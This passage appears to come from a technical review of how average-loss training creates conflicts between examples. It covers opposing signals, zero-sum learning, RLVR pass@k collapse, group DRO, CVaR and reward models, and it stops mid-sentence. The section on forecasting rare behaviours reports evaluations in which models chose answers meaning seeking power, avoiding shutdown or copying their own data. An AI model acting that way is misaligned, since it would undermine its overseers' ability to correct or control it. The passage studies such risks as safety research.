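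In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) describe how such conflicts arise and fade in image networks. They trained a ResNet-18 network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using the full dataset at every step, and tracked the loss on each image. The images whose losses changed most in a single step formed recognizable pairs of groups, such as planes and other objects against a blue sky, or cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights. They call the shared features "opposing signals" because using them to lower the loss on one group raises it on the other. They found similar pairs in text, where a colon often comes before either "the" or a new line.

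Early in training, the network can detect blue sky but can't yet tell a bird from a plane. The fastest way to lower the loss is to give each class a probability equal to its share of the images with sky. At this balance, the gradients from the bird and plane images cancel, but training continues to improve other features. Training also strengthens the network's response to sky, so the same change in the weights has a larger effect on the output. Eventually the steps overshoot the balance, making "plane" more likely for every image with sky on one step and less likely on the next.

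The one-parameter model does the same if the learning rate is too high. Each step multiplies the distance from w = 5 by 1 − 2α. At a learning rate of 1.1, that factor is −1.2, so w jumps over the minimum and lands further away:

| Step | w | Loss on a | Loss on b | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 26 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 12.7 | 41.5 | 27.1 |

The average hardly changes, while the losses on a and b swing widely in opposite directions. In CIFAR-10, the swings are even harder to see in the average because the opposing groups are a small part of the data. The swings become visible when they grow large enough to make the overall loss spike.

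The oscillation ends as the network comes to rely on better features. The group that the sky feature is currently harming has the higher loss and the larger gradient, so training reduces the network's reliance on sky and shifts it to other features. To test this account, Rosenfeld and Risteski gave the network a plain block of sky colour at different points in training. Its response grew rapidly at first, then slowly shrank once the class probabilities began to oscillate. In another image network, trained with steps too small to cause oscillation, the response to such features kept growing.

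The opposing groups were extreme cases, but milder conflict was widespread. At each step, the loss rose on about half of all training images.

Rosenfeld and Risteski identified the groups by eye and did not formally define an opposing signal. For a simplified two-layer linear network, they proved that opposing signals make the loss more sharply curved, but they did not prove that the oscillation follows. They proposed that these signals cause the "edge of stability", a state many networks reach during training in which the learning rate times the loss's greatest curvature is about 2. Above 2, steps along the most curved direction overshoot the minimum and land farther from it than they started.

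*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) later tested how this state affects different groups of examples. A small network learned to distinguish cars from trucks. When it reached the edge of stability, the researchers split the run into two copies. One kept the same learning rate and stayed at the edge, while the other halved the rate and temporarily left the edge. The copies were identical until the split, so any later difference came from the change in learning rate.

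The copy at the edge made faster progress on mislabeled images and on images that the researchers had altered to be very unusual. It made slower progress on typical images and those near the boundary between the classes. The comparison allowed for the different step sizes. The researchers had altered the unusual images all in the same direction, which gave them similar gradients. When they instead altered each image by the same amount in a random direction, most of the advantage on these images disappeared.

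Kwag and colleagues provide causal evidence that the learning rate affects which examples a network learns first, and that a group of examples has more influence when its gradients agree. They don't show that opposing groups bring networks to the edge of stability. The pattern recurred in other small image networks but weakened as the number of classes grew.

### Zero-sum learning in language models

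Language models learn quickly at first, then slow down abruptly. Mircea and colleagues studied this slowdown in models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. It came after roughly 5,000 of the 262,144 training steps. They attribute it to "zero-sum learning", in which loss falls on some tokens as it rises on others.

They measured this with a quantity called destructive interference. If Δℓᵢ is the change in the loss on token i between two points in training, then

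D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|.

D is 0 when every loss moves in the same direction and 1 when the increases and decreases cancel completely. If one loss falls by 3 and another rises by 1, the net change is 2 out of a total movement of 4, so D is 0.5. If one falls by 21 and another rises by 19, D is 0.95.

The change in the average loss has size M · (1 − D), where M is the average size of the change on a token. During the slowdown, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so 1 − D fell from 0.5 to 0.05 and progress became ten times slower. M also fell, from 0.75 to 0.5, which slowed progress by a further factor of 1.5. Most of the slowdown therefore came from changes that cancelled.

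Mircea and colleagues applied the same formula to the gradients at each parameter and found a similar pattern, with opposition between tokens peaking at about the time of the slowdown. Opposition was already high at the start of training, but when most of a sum cancels, a little more cancellation makes a large difference. For example, if cancellation rises from 90% to 99%, the remaining sum is a tenth as large.

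They also checked whether the inner-product rule holds for updates of realistic size. After the slowdown, the actual changes in tokens' losses correlated almost perfectly with the first-order predictions, so overshooting is an unlikely explanation. The loss also became flatter along the direction of the updates at the time of the slowdown, which doesn't fit the growing oscillations that Rosenfeld and Risteski saw in image networks.

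### Why larger models slow down less

Larger models reached a lower loss before slowing down, and they improved faster afterwards. From then on, the loss was roughly proportional to the number of training steps raised to a small negative power, so each doubling of the number of steps lowered it by about the same percentage.

| Parameters | Loss at the slowdown | Later reduction per doubling of steps | Final loss |
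|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 0.9% | 3.88 |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 1.6% | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 2.4% | 2.80 |

Most of the larger models' advantage at the slowdown already existed by step 32, when they had larger gradients and learned faster. Their advantage afterwards came with less interference between tokens. Surprisingly, the tokens' gradients opposed each other slightly more in larger models when averaged over all parameters. But larger models also had more parameters on which the gradients mostly agreed, which gave training more directions that could help many tokens at once.

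### Cause or coincidence?

The formula M · (1 − D) is an identity that holds for any set of changes. It shows that the slowdown consisted mainly of cancellation, but not what caused the cancellation or whether removing it would speed up training. Gradients must cancel near any minimum, so some cancellation would appear once a model had learned most of what its tokens have in common.

Some of the opposition is unavoidable. If a context is followed by one token 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, even the best model has opposing gradients. The slope of the loss with respect to the more common token's score is −0.3 on 70% of occurrences and +0.7 on the rest, and these average to zero.

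A direct test would change only how much the gradients oppose each other. The closest evidence comes from training a 144-million-parameter model with different optimizers, which turn gradients into updates in different ways. With AdEMAMix, interference was usually lower after the slowdown than with the standard optimizer, AdamW, and the loss fell faster. With Muon, interference rose sooner, and the slowdown came after about 1,600 steps instead of 5,650. Interference and the slowdown changed together in both cases, but changing the optimizer also changes much else, and training with Muon became unstable.

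Mircea and colleagues measured less interference when they compared the losses over more training steps, which means that later steps undid some of the harm from earlier ones. They acknowledge that their gradient analysis covers single steps, while the slowdown develops over many steps.

Earlier training can make the gradients of different examples more aligned. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared models with and without language pretraining as they learned to forecast time series. In the pretrained models, the gradients of different series were aligned from the first step, and the loss fell immediately. In models that started from random weights, the gradients were almost unrelated until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when the loss also began to fall. The paper interprets this as pretraining resolving the opposition that Mircea and colleagues described,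 but the experiment shows only that pretraining created alignment. Unrelated gradients have an inner product near zero, so a step on one series would leave the loss on the others roughly unchanged.

### Rewordings of one task

Even different wordings of the same question can produce conflicting updates. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, using several prompt templates for each dataset. One template might ask for the most plausible cause of an event, while another asks the model to complete a sentence ending in "because".

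The researchers computed a separate update for each template and found an average cosine similarity of 0.54 between them. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two updates divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The updates also had conflicting signs on 57% to 64% of parameters, but this count gives a tiny disagreement the same weight as a large one. The positive similarity suggests that a small step on one template usually helps the others too, so the share of conflicting signs exaggerates the harm.

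Sadrieh and Štefánik then compared ways of building batches. They recommend either using only one template per batch or randomly shuffling all templates and examples together. They attribute the weaker results of putting all templates of an example in one batch to interfering gradients. Their scores on the two smallest models only partly support this. The scores measure overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1, on tasks not in the training data.

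| Score on the worst wording | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.210 | 0.308 |
| One template per batch | 0.363 | 0.449 |
| All templates of an example in one batch | 0.379 | 0.452 |

Training on several templates helped a great deal. Putting all of an example's templates in one batch did not lower the score on the worst wording, but it reduced other scores. Qwen3's average was 0.556 with this method and 0.563 with one template per batch. Llama's score on the best wording was 0.608 with this method and 0.629 with training on a single template.

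The inner-product rule also gives a reason to doubt the explanation. To first order, two small steps taken one after the other have the same effect as one step on the sum of their losses. Separating the templates doesn't remove the conflict, because the second step can undo part of the first. Any benefit must come from something else, such as curvature or the way the optimizer scales its updates.

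### When learning one problem harms another

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also optimizes an average. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely. This raises pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt. Researchers also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with success rate p, it is

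1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average success rate is 25.5%, and it has a 92% chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0.01%, the average rises to 45%, but the chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts falls to 2.5%.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, argued that this happens because training on some problems harms others. They used a version of the inner-product rule. When the model trains on one answer, the log-probability of an answer to another problem changes by approximately

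learning rate × advantage × inner product of the two answers' gradients.

The advantage is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. If the gradients for two problems point in opposite directions, making a right answer to one more likely makes the answer to the other less likely.

The researchers trained three models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@256 fell below its starting value after about 300 steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model on the Minerva benchmark, pass@1 rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Success with many attempts fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of the three models and four benchmarks.

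Nguyen and colleagues call the result "winner-take-all". The model gets many right answers to learn from on problems it can already solve. When all its attempts at a problem are wrong, it gets no signal from that problem, so nothing counteracts the harm from training on the others. As training went on, the original model's correct solutions to other problems became less likely, and this decline correlated with the fall in pass@128. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, since those solutions would also become less likely if the model came to prefer a different correct method.

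Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the collapse to too much training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise this chance much, but it narrows the range of answers the model gives. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the original model. This also fits the interference account, because overtraining on solved problems can reduce success on others only through the parameters they share.

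A more serious challenge is that trained models may not always fall behind their originals when both get many attempts. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested nine public models for this reversal with the usual limits on answer length. Only one narrowly passed a statistical test for it, and none did after a correction for multiple tests. The limits also distorted the comparison by cutting off the original models' long answers more often than the trained models'. With a much higher limit and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed a reversal, but two with 7 billion did not.

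Yang also found that hard problems improved on average, contrary to the simple version of winner-take-all. The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the original model could solve, where the trained model settled on a single wrong answer. Success rates before training don't predict which problems will suffer. The original model solved two competition problems equally often, 14 times in 128 attempts, but after training, one trained model solved the first 105 times and never solved the second. Two models showed a genuine reversal, and for at least one of them, DeepScaleR, the training data included none of the test problems, so the harm must have come from training on other problems.

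Smaller experiments show that training on a mix of problems can help or harm. *POPE* (2026) found that adding an unrelated easy problem to training stalled progress on a hard one, while adding a closely related easy problem sped it up slightly. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several subjects with one trained only on mathematics. On 30 competition problems, the model trained on several subjects did better on 16, worse on 11 and equally well on 3.

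Training on hard problems can also make a model worse at easy ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* by the same lead author, found that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend what the model could solve, but if it went on too long, the model began to forget the easy ones. The same thing happened in a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, some of which were rare early in training. Reinforcement learning on the rare digits first increased the share of images the network could classify correctly within a given number of attempts, then reduced it as the loss on the common digits rose.

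Problems can interfere even if they never share a batch. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time and found that relearning one skill could suppress skills the models had learned earlier.

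## Rare cases and minority groups

When examples conflict, each kind influences the average loss in proportion to how often it occurs, so the network tends to fit common cases at the expense of rare ones. Log loss partly offsets this by giving badly predicted examples a larger gradient than well-predicted ones. Researchers have also designed objectives that put extra weight on groups or examples with high losses.

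### Frequency and influence

Suppose a failure occurs once in a million examples and has a loss of 10, so the model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.005%. The failure adds 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 to the average loss, the same amount as an extra loss of 0.001 on one example in a hundred. If fixing the failure raised the loss on those more common examples by more than 0.001, the model with the lowest average loss would still have the failure. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for rare facts follow from the same arithmetic.

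The size of the gradient has the opposite effect. With log loss and two possible answers, the slope for each example is one minus the probability of the right answer. It is 0.99 when that probability is 1% and 0.001 when it is 99.9%, so one badly wrong example contributes as much to the gradient as 990 easy ones. As the network improves on the easy examples, their gradients shrink further and the hard example's share of the total grows. This helps a flexible network eventually fit its rare examples.

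The protection is limited because the slope never exceeds 1. If 999,999 easy examples all pull against one hard example, the hard example can balance them only once their probabilities reach about 99.9999%.

### Many easy examples against one hard one

*Minimizing Close-k Aggregate Loss Improves Classification* (He and Zou, 2018) showed that easy examples can outweigh hard ones so much that the model misclassifies training examples it could have got right.

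A model gives each input x the score x − b, where the boundary b is its only parameter. It assigns "positive" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The training data consist of 100 positive examples at x = 3 and one negative example at x = −1. Any boundary between −1 and 3 classifies all of them correctly.

| Boundary | Loss on each positive example | Loss on the negative example | Average loss | Mistakes |
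|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.051 | 0 |
| −1.93 | 0.007 | 1.263 | 0.020 | 1 |

With the boundary at 0, the loss on each positive example has a slope of only 0.047, but these slopes add up to 4.7, compared with 0.27 for the negative example. Training therefore moves the boundary left, past the negative example, to −1.93, where the opposing slopes are equal in size. This move cuts the average loss by more than half but misclassifies the negative example, which is the only error.

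A more flexible model would avoid the mistake by drawing a boundary between the two groups. If it could also multiply its scores by a large number, it could bring every loss close to zero. He and Zou trace the problem to restrictions on which functions the model can represent. With unlimited data and no such restrictions, minimizing the average logistic loss gives the fewest possible errors, but this is not guaranteed when the model is restricted, for example to straight-line boundaries.

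Rare examples can also determine what a model learns if they are extreme enough. He and Zou describe a dataset in which examples at −1 are negative and examples at +1 are positive, but two distant outliers have the opposite labels. For a linear model, an example's gradient grows with the size of its input. If there are 100 ordinary examples of each class, a positive outlier at −1,000 and a negative one at +1,000, the two outliers together contribute ten times as much to the gradient as the 200 ordinary examples. The line with the lowest average loss classifies only the outliers correctly, so it makes 200 mistakes, while another line would make only two.

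As a remedy, He and Zou propose close-k loss, which starts with the ordinary average and gradually restricts training to the k examples nearest the decision boundary. With logistic loss, linear classifiers trained this way were significantly more accurate than those trained on the average on 27% of 94 standard datasets, and significantly less accurate on none. For small neural networks, close-k loss was better on 8% of the datasets and worse on 2%. This smaller gain is consistent with the idea that flexible models have to compromise less.

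### Training on the worst group

Close-k loss targets mistakes in general. To protect a particular minority, developers can divide the examples into groups and measure the average loss L_g(w) on each group g. The worst-group loss is the highest of these:

L_worst(w) = max over g of L_g(w).

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes this quantity instead of the overall average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical algorithm for it. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the algorithm updates the weights by

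new q_g = q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · L_h),

where η controls how fast they change. It then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ q_g · L_g. If two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.1 and 2, an η of 0.1 raises the second group's weight from 50% to about 55%. The weight keeps rising relative to the first group's as long as its loss stays higher.

In the one-parameter model with three copies of a and one of b, minimizing the worse of the two losses instead of the average loss moves the output from 2.5 to 5. This lowers the loss on b from 56.25 to 25, but raises the loss on a from 6.25 to 25 and the average loss from 18.75 to 25.

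For bowl-shaped losses, some fixed set of weights on the groups gives the same solution as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues show that this can fail for losses of other shapes. In the earlier example of two models, no weighted sum selects a balanced solution with losses of 0.6 and 0.6. Minimizing the worst-group loss does select it, because its worst-group loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for either of the two models.

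### The Waterbirds experiment

To test group DRO on image networks, Sagawa and colleagues created a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background usually, but not always, indicates the type of bird. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land.

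Researchers trained a ResNet-50 on either the average loss or the worst-group loss, using three setups for each. The first used standard settings until the network had fitted the training data, the second added a strong penalty on large parameters, and the third stopped training early. The penalty and early stopping are both forms of regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data.

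| Accuracy on new images | Average loss: overall | Average loss: worst group | Group DRO: overall | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard training, both networks classified every training image correctly, including all the waterbirds on land, so the poor result of 60.0% did not come from a compromise on the training data. Under the strong penalty, the networks could no longer fit every training image, and the choice of objective mattered far more. The network trained on average loss classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly in training, while the network trained with group DRO classified 97.5% correctly.

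Without extra regularization, group DRO improved the result on Waterbirds by 17 points but made no difference on CelebA, where group DRO and average-loss training both reached 41.1%. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognize blond hair, and the rare group was blond men. A strong penalty raised group DRO's result on CelebA to 86.7% and lowered that of average-loss training to 37.8%.

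Accuracy also drops more for small groups when a model moves from training data to new data. With the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. To make small groups count for more, Sagawa and colleagues added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by experiment. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and overall accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

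### Fitting a minority without learning the general rule

A network can fit all 56 training images of waterbirds on land and still fail on new ones if it relies on the background for most images and memorizes the exceptions. Learning what waterbirds look like would also fit the 56 images, and it would work on new ones.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that large networks tend towards solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. If the exceptions to a shortcut are rare, a network may need to memorize less by using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions than by learning the general rule and memorizing the noisy examples that don't fit it. In their experiments, making a network larger could raise its error on minority groups even as its average error fell. Removing majority examples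 from the training data gave low minority error in large networks, whereas giving minority examples more weight did not. A large network can therefore fit conflicting training examples without compromise and still do badly on new minority examples.

Relying on a shortcut can improve the ordinary test score. As long as most birds appear on their usual backgrounds, for example, the background helps identify the bird. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between this reliance and the loss on new data from the same source as the training data.

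Delzer and Bender (2026) report a more extreme case in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained networks on 800 images, with only eight in each rare group. In a synthetic task, the network had to judge whether a small square was bright or dark, and the brightness of the background was a misleading clue. It classified all the training images correctly, but only 1.8% of new images from the group where it did worst.

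### Why reweighting can have no effect

Once a network has fitted every example, both the average loss and the worst-group loss are practically zero, so a different solution would barely lower either one. Weighting the examples differently during training could still lead to a different perfect fit, but it often leads to the same one.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that reweighting examples doesn't change the final solution for linear models trained with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. Reweighting changes how much each input contributes, but the total change is still a combination of the same inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one reachable point fits all the examples, so any weighting that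 brings the training loss to zero ends there. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide networks trained with small steps, provided that the example weights converge and none shrinks to zero. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

Earlier experiments found the same thing in ordinary networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The class weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but this effect had mostly disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. By then, networks trained with different class weights made the same predictions about as often as networks trained with the same class weights but different random starting points. A penalty on large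 parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common form of regularization, did not.

Regularization restores the effect of the weights because it keeps the network from fitting every example closely. The weights then help determine which examples it fits poorly, just as the proportions of a and b do in the one-parameter model.

### Where these methods stand

Training on average loss still does badly on these tests. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared average-loss training with eleven other methods, including their own, POTER. POTER gives a training example more weight if its features resemble those of minority examples from the same class in a small reference set. CivilComments, the third dataset below, tests how well a model recognizes toxic comments, with groups based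 on the identities that the comments mention. The figures in brackets are overall accuracy.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 62.6% (97.3%) | 47.7% (94.9%) | 58.6% (92.1%) |
| Group DRO | 90.6% (92.7%) | 89.3% (92.6%) | 69.0% (89.9%) |
| POTER | 90.9% (92.7%) | 90.4% (91.2%) | 71.0% (89.9%) |

Group DRO remains close to the best results on the two image datasets, and every gain in the table comes with a drop of a few points in overall accuracy. The baseline varies between studies. *SAGE* (2026) reports 73.2% on the worst Waterbirds group for average-loss training, more than ten points above Jo and colleagues' figure. It also reports 92.9% for deep feature reweighting, which trains a network on the average loss and then retrains only its last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. The improvement from retraining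 only the last layer suggests that the network had learned to recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight in its final decision.

Gains are smaller on language tasks. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. *UNMASK* (2026) found that the best of seven correction methods raised the worst-group accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from 62% to 74%. Retraining only the last layer instead lowered it to 38%. RoBERTa, a related model with improved pretraining, scored 71% with no correction and 77% with the best methods. The worst group had only 87 test examples, so each one changed the score by more than a percentage point.

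Results are much less reliable when the minority is tiny. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO and last-layer retraining to the networks they had trained with eight examples in each rare group:

| Worst-group accuracy | No correction | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark squares | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Smiling faces | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Blond hair | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
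| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% |

Neither method helped consistently. Developers usually choose between versions of a model by testing them on separate validation data, but here that data held only two examples from each rare group, so the choice depended heavily on luck. The test may also understate both methods, because Delzer and Bender used group DRO to repair finished networks instead of training new ones, and they retrained the last layers on images the networks had already seen.

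Both methods need to know which group each example belongs to, but these labels are rarely available. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering the image regions that the network relied on. This worked well for the squares but gave no usable labels for blond hair, where the misleading clue was gender.

### Tail losses without group labels

If nobody knows the groups, training can focus on the examples with the highest losses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss on the worst fraction α of the examples. Its formula is

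CVaR_α(w) = min over c of { c + (1/(αn)) · Σ max(fᵢ(w) − c, 0) },

where the best c is the loss that separates the worst fraction from the rest. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 0.1 and a tenth has a loss of 5. The average is 0.59, but with α = 0.2, CVaR is the mean of the two highest losses, 2.55.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) explains how CVaR protects unknown groups. CVaR is the average loss on the worst fraction α of examples, so no group that makes up at least α of the data can have a higher average loss. Lowering CVaR therefore lowers an upper limit on the average loss of every such group. The protection also covers collections of examples that have nothing in common except high losses, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that such broad objectives can produce overly pessimistic models.

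Tilted loss changes the emphasis gradually instead of cutting off at a fraction. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, define it as

(1/t) · log[(1/n) · Σ exp(t · fᵢ(w))].

As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. It approaches the highest single loss as t grows, and the lowest as t becomes very negative. For the same ten examples, it is 2.76 at t = 1 and 0.20 at t = −1. Each example's gradient has a weight proportional to exp(t · fᵢ), so the example with a loss of 5 receives 94% of the total weight at t = 1, compared with 10% in the ordinary average and almost none at t = −1.

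### Mislabeled examples

An example may have a high loss because it is valid but rare, in which case training should emphasize it, or because someone labeled it wrongly, in which case training should ignore it. The loss alone doesn't show which is true, so objectives that protect minorities by emphasizing high-loss examples also give more weight to errors in the data.

Zhai and colleagues saw this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR did worse than average-loss training, even for the worst-served group, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. They then removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples, and CVaR became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, CVaR's performance collapsed again, while average-loss training got only slightly worse. Their remedy is to set aside a small fraction of examples with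 the highest losses and apply CVaR to the rest. This improved results, but the developer has to guess how much of the data is bad. *Contextures* (2025) also acknowledges that not all the examples removed from COMPAS were outliers.

Even when the groups are known, wrong training labels can sharply reduce worst-group accuracy. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 54.8% on CelebA. POTER, which doesn't use losses to set its weights, still reached 85.3% and 78.2%. It does this by relying on a reference set with correct class and group labels, so someone must still find and check some minority examples.

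### When a robust objective changes nothing

Some of these objectives turn out to be effectively the same as the ordinary one. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) studies "criterion collapse", in which minimizing one quantity also minimizes another.

The clearest case is zero-one error. Each example's loss is either 0 or 1, so the error rate determines the whole distribution of losses, and the tail can't be improved separately. If a model's error rate is 5%, the worst 20% of examples contain all its errors, so its CVaR with α = 0.2 is 25%. For a model with an error rate of 8%, it is 40%. A lower error rate never gives a higher CVaR, so the model with the fewest errors is also the best by CVaR. The same is true of tilted loss with a positive t.

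Training normally uses smoother losses that can take many values, but Holland showed that collapse can still happen with them. For many common two-class losses, minimizing the tilted loss also minimizes the error rate if the model is flexible enough. With a limited model, minimizing the tilted loss and minimizing the error rate can lead to different solutions.

Worst-group error doesn't collapse in this way when the groups are known. Suppose 90% of the examples belong to one group. A model with error rates of 1% on that group and 40% on the other has an overall error rate of 4.9%. A model with rates of 6% and 10% has a higher overall error rate, 6.4%, but a much lower worst-group error. The group labels add information that isn't in the overall distribution of losses.

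### Rare behaviours in deployed language models

Test averages can also hide rare failures. If a language model behaves badly in one response out of a million, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing the behaviour. But a service that used the model to answer a billion prompts a day would produce about 1,000 bad responses in that time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from small tests. Instead of recording only whether a prompt led to the behaviour, they estimated the probability that it would, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. This can be informative even if every response in the test was harmless. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour is

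1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ).

For a million prompts, each with a one-in-a-million probability, this is 63%. No single prompt is dangerous in that case, but a few prompts often account for most of the risk. The method therefore focuses on the highest probabilities and how they grow with the number of prompts.

Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest probability, p, roughly follows a power law in the number of prompts, so each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks −log p by about the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again gives a probability of 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and doing so once more gives 1.7% for the riskiest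 of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

Tests of the method on Anthropic models from 2024 used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When the behaviour was giving out dangerous chemical or biological information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of the most extreme ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

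A second set of tests used prompts for ordinary roles, with no attempt to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, for roles such as sales or medical assistant. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own data elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not.

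These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, far short of the billions a deployed model may receive. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what a model does in open-ended work. Jones and colleagues didn't investigate what caused the rare behaviours, so their results don't show that training on average loss did.

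## Reward models trained on people who disagree

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. Raters often disagree, but the reward model gives each answer only one score, so the way it combines their preferences determines whose preferences the finished model's answers reflect.

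### From comparisons to scores

A rater sees a prompt with two answers, a and b, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. If one answer's score is higher by 1, its probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its probability is 95%. Training minimizes the log loss on the raters' choices. If these are the only two answers and 60% of raters prefer answer a, the loss is lowest when a's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

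*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method treats conflicting choices as noisy observations of one shared standard. Under that assumption, a 60/40 split means answer a is slightly better and some raters made mistakes. But the same split appears if 60% of raters strongly prefer answer a and 40% strongly prefer answer b. The reward model receives the prompt and the answer, but the rater's identity is hidden context, so the model can't distinguish the two cases.

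### Training towards high scores

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. Researchers call π the policy. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

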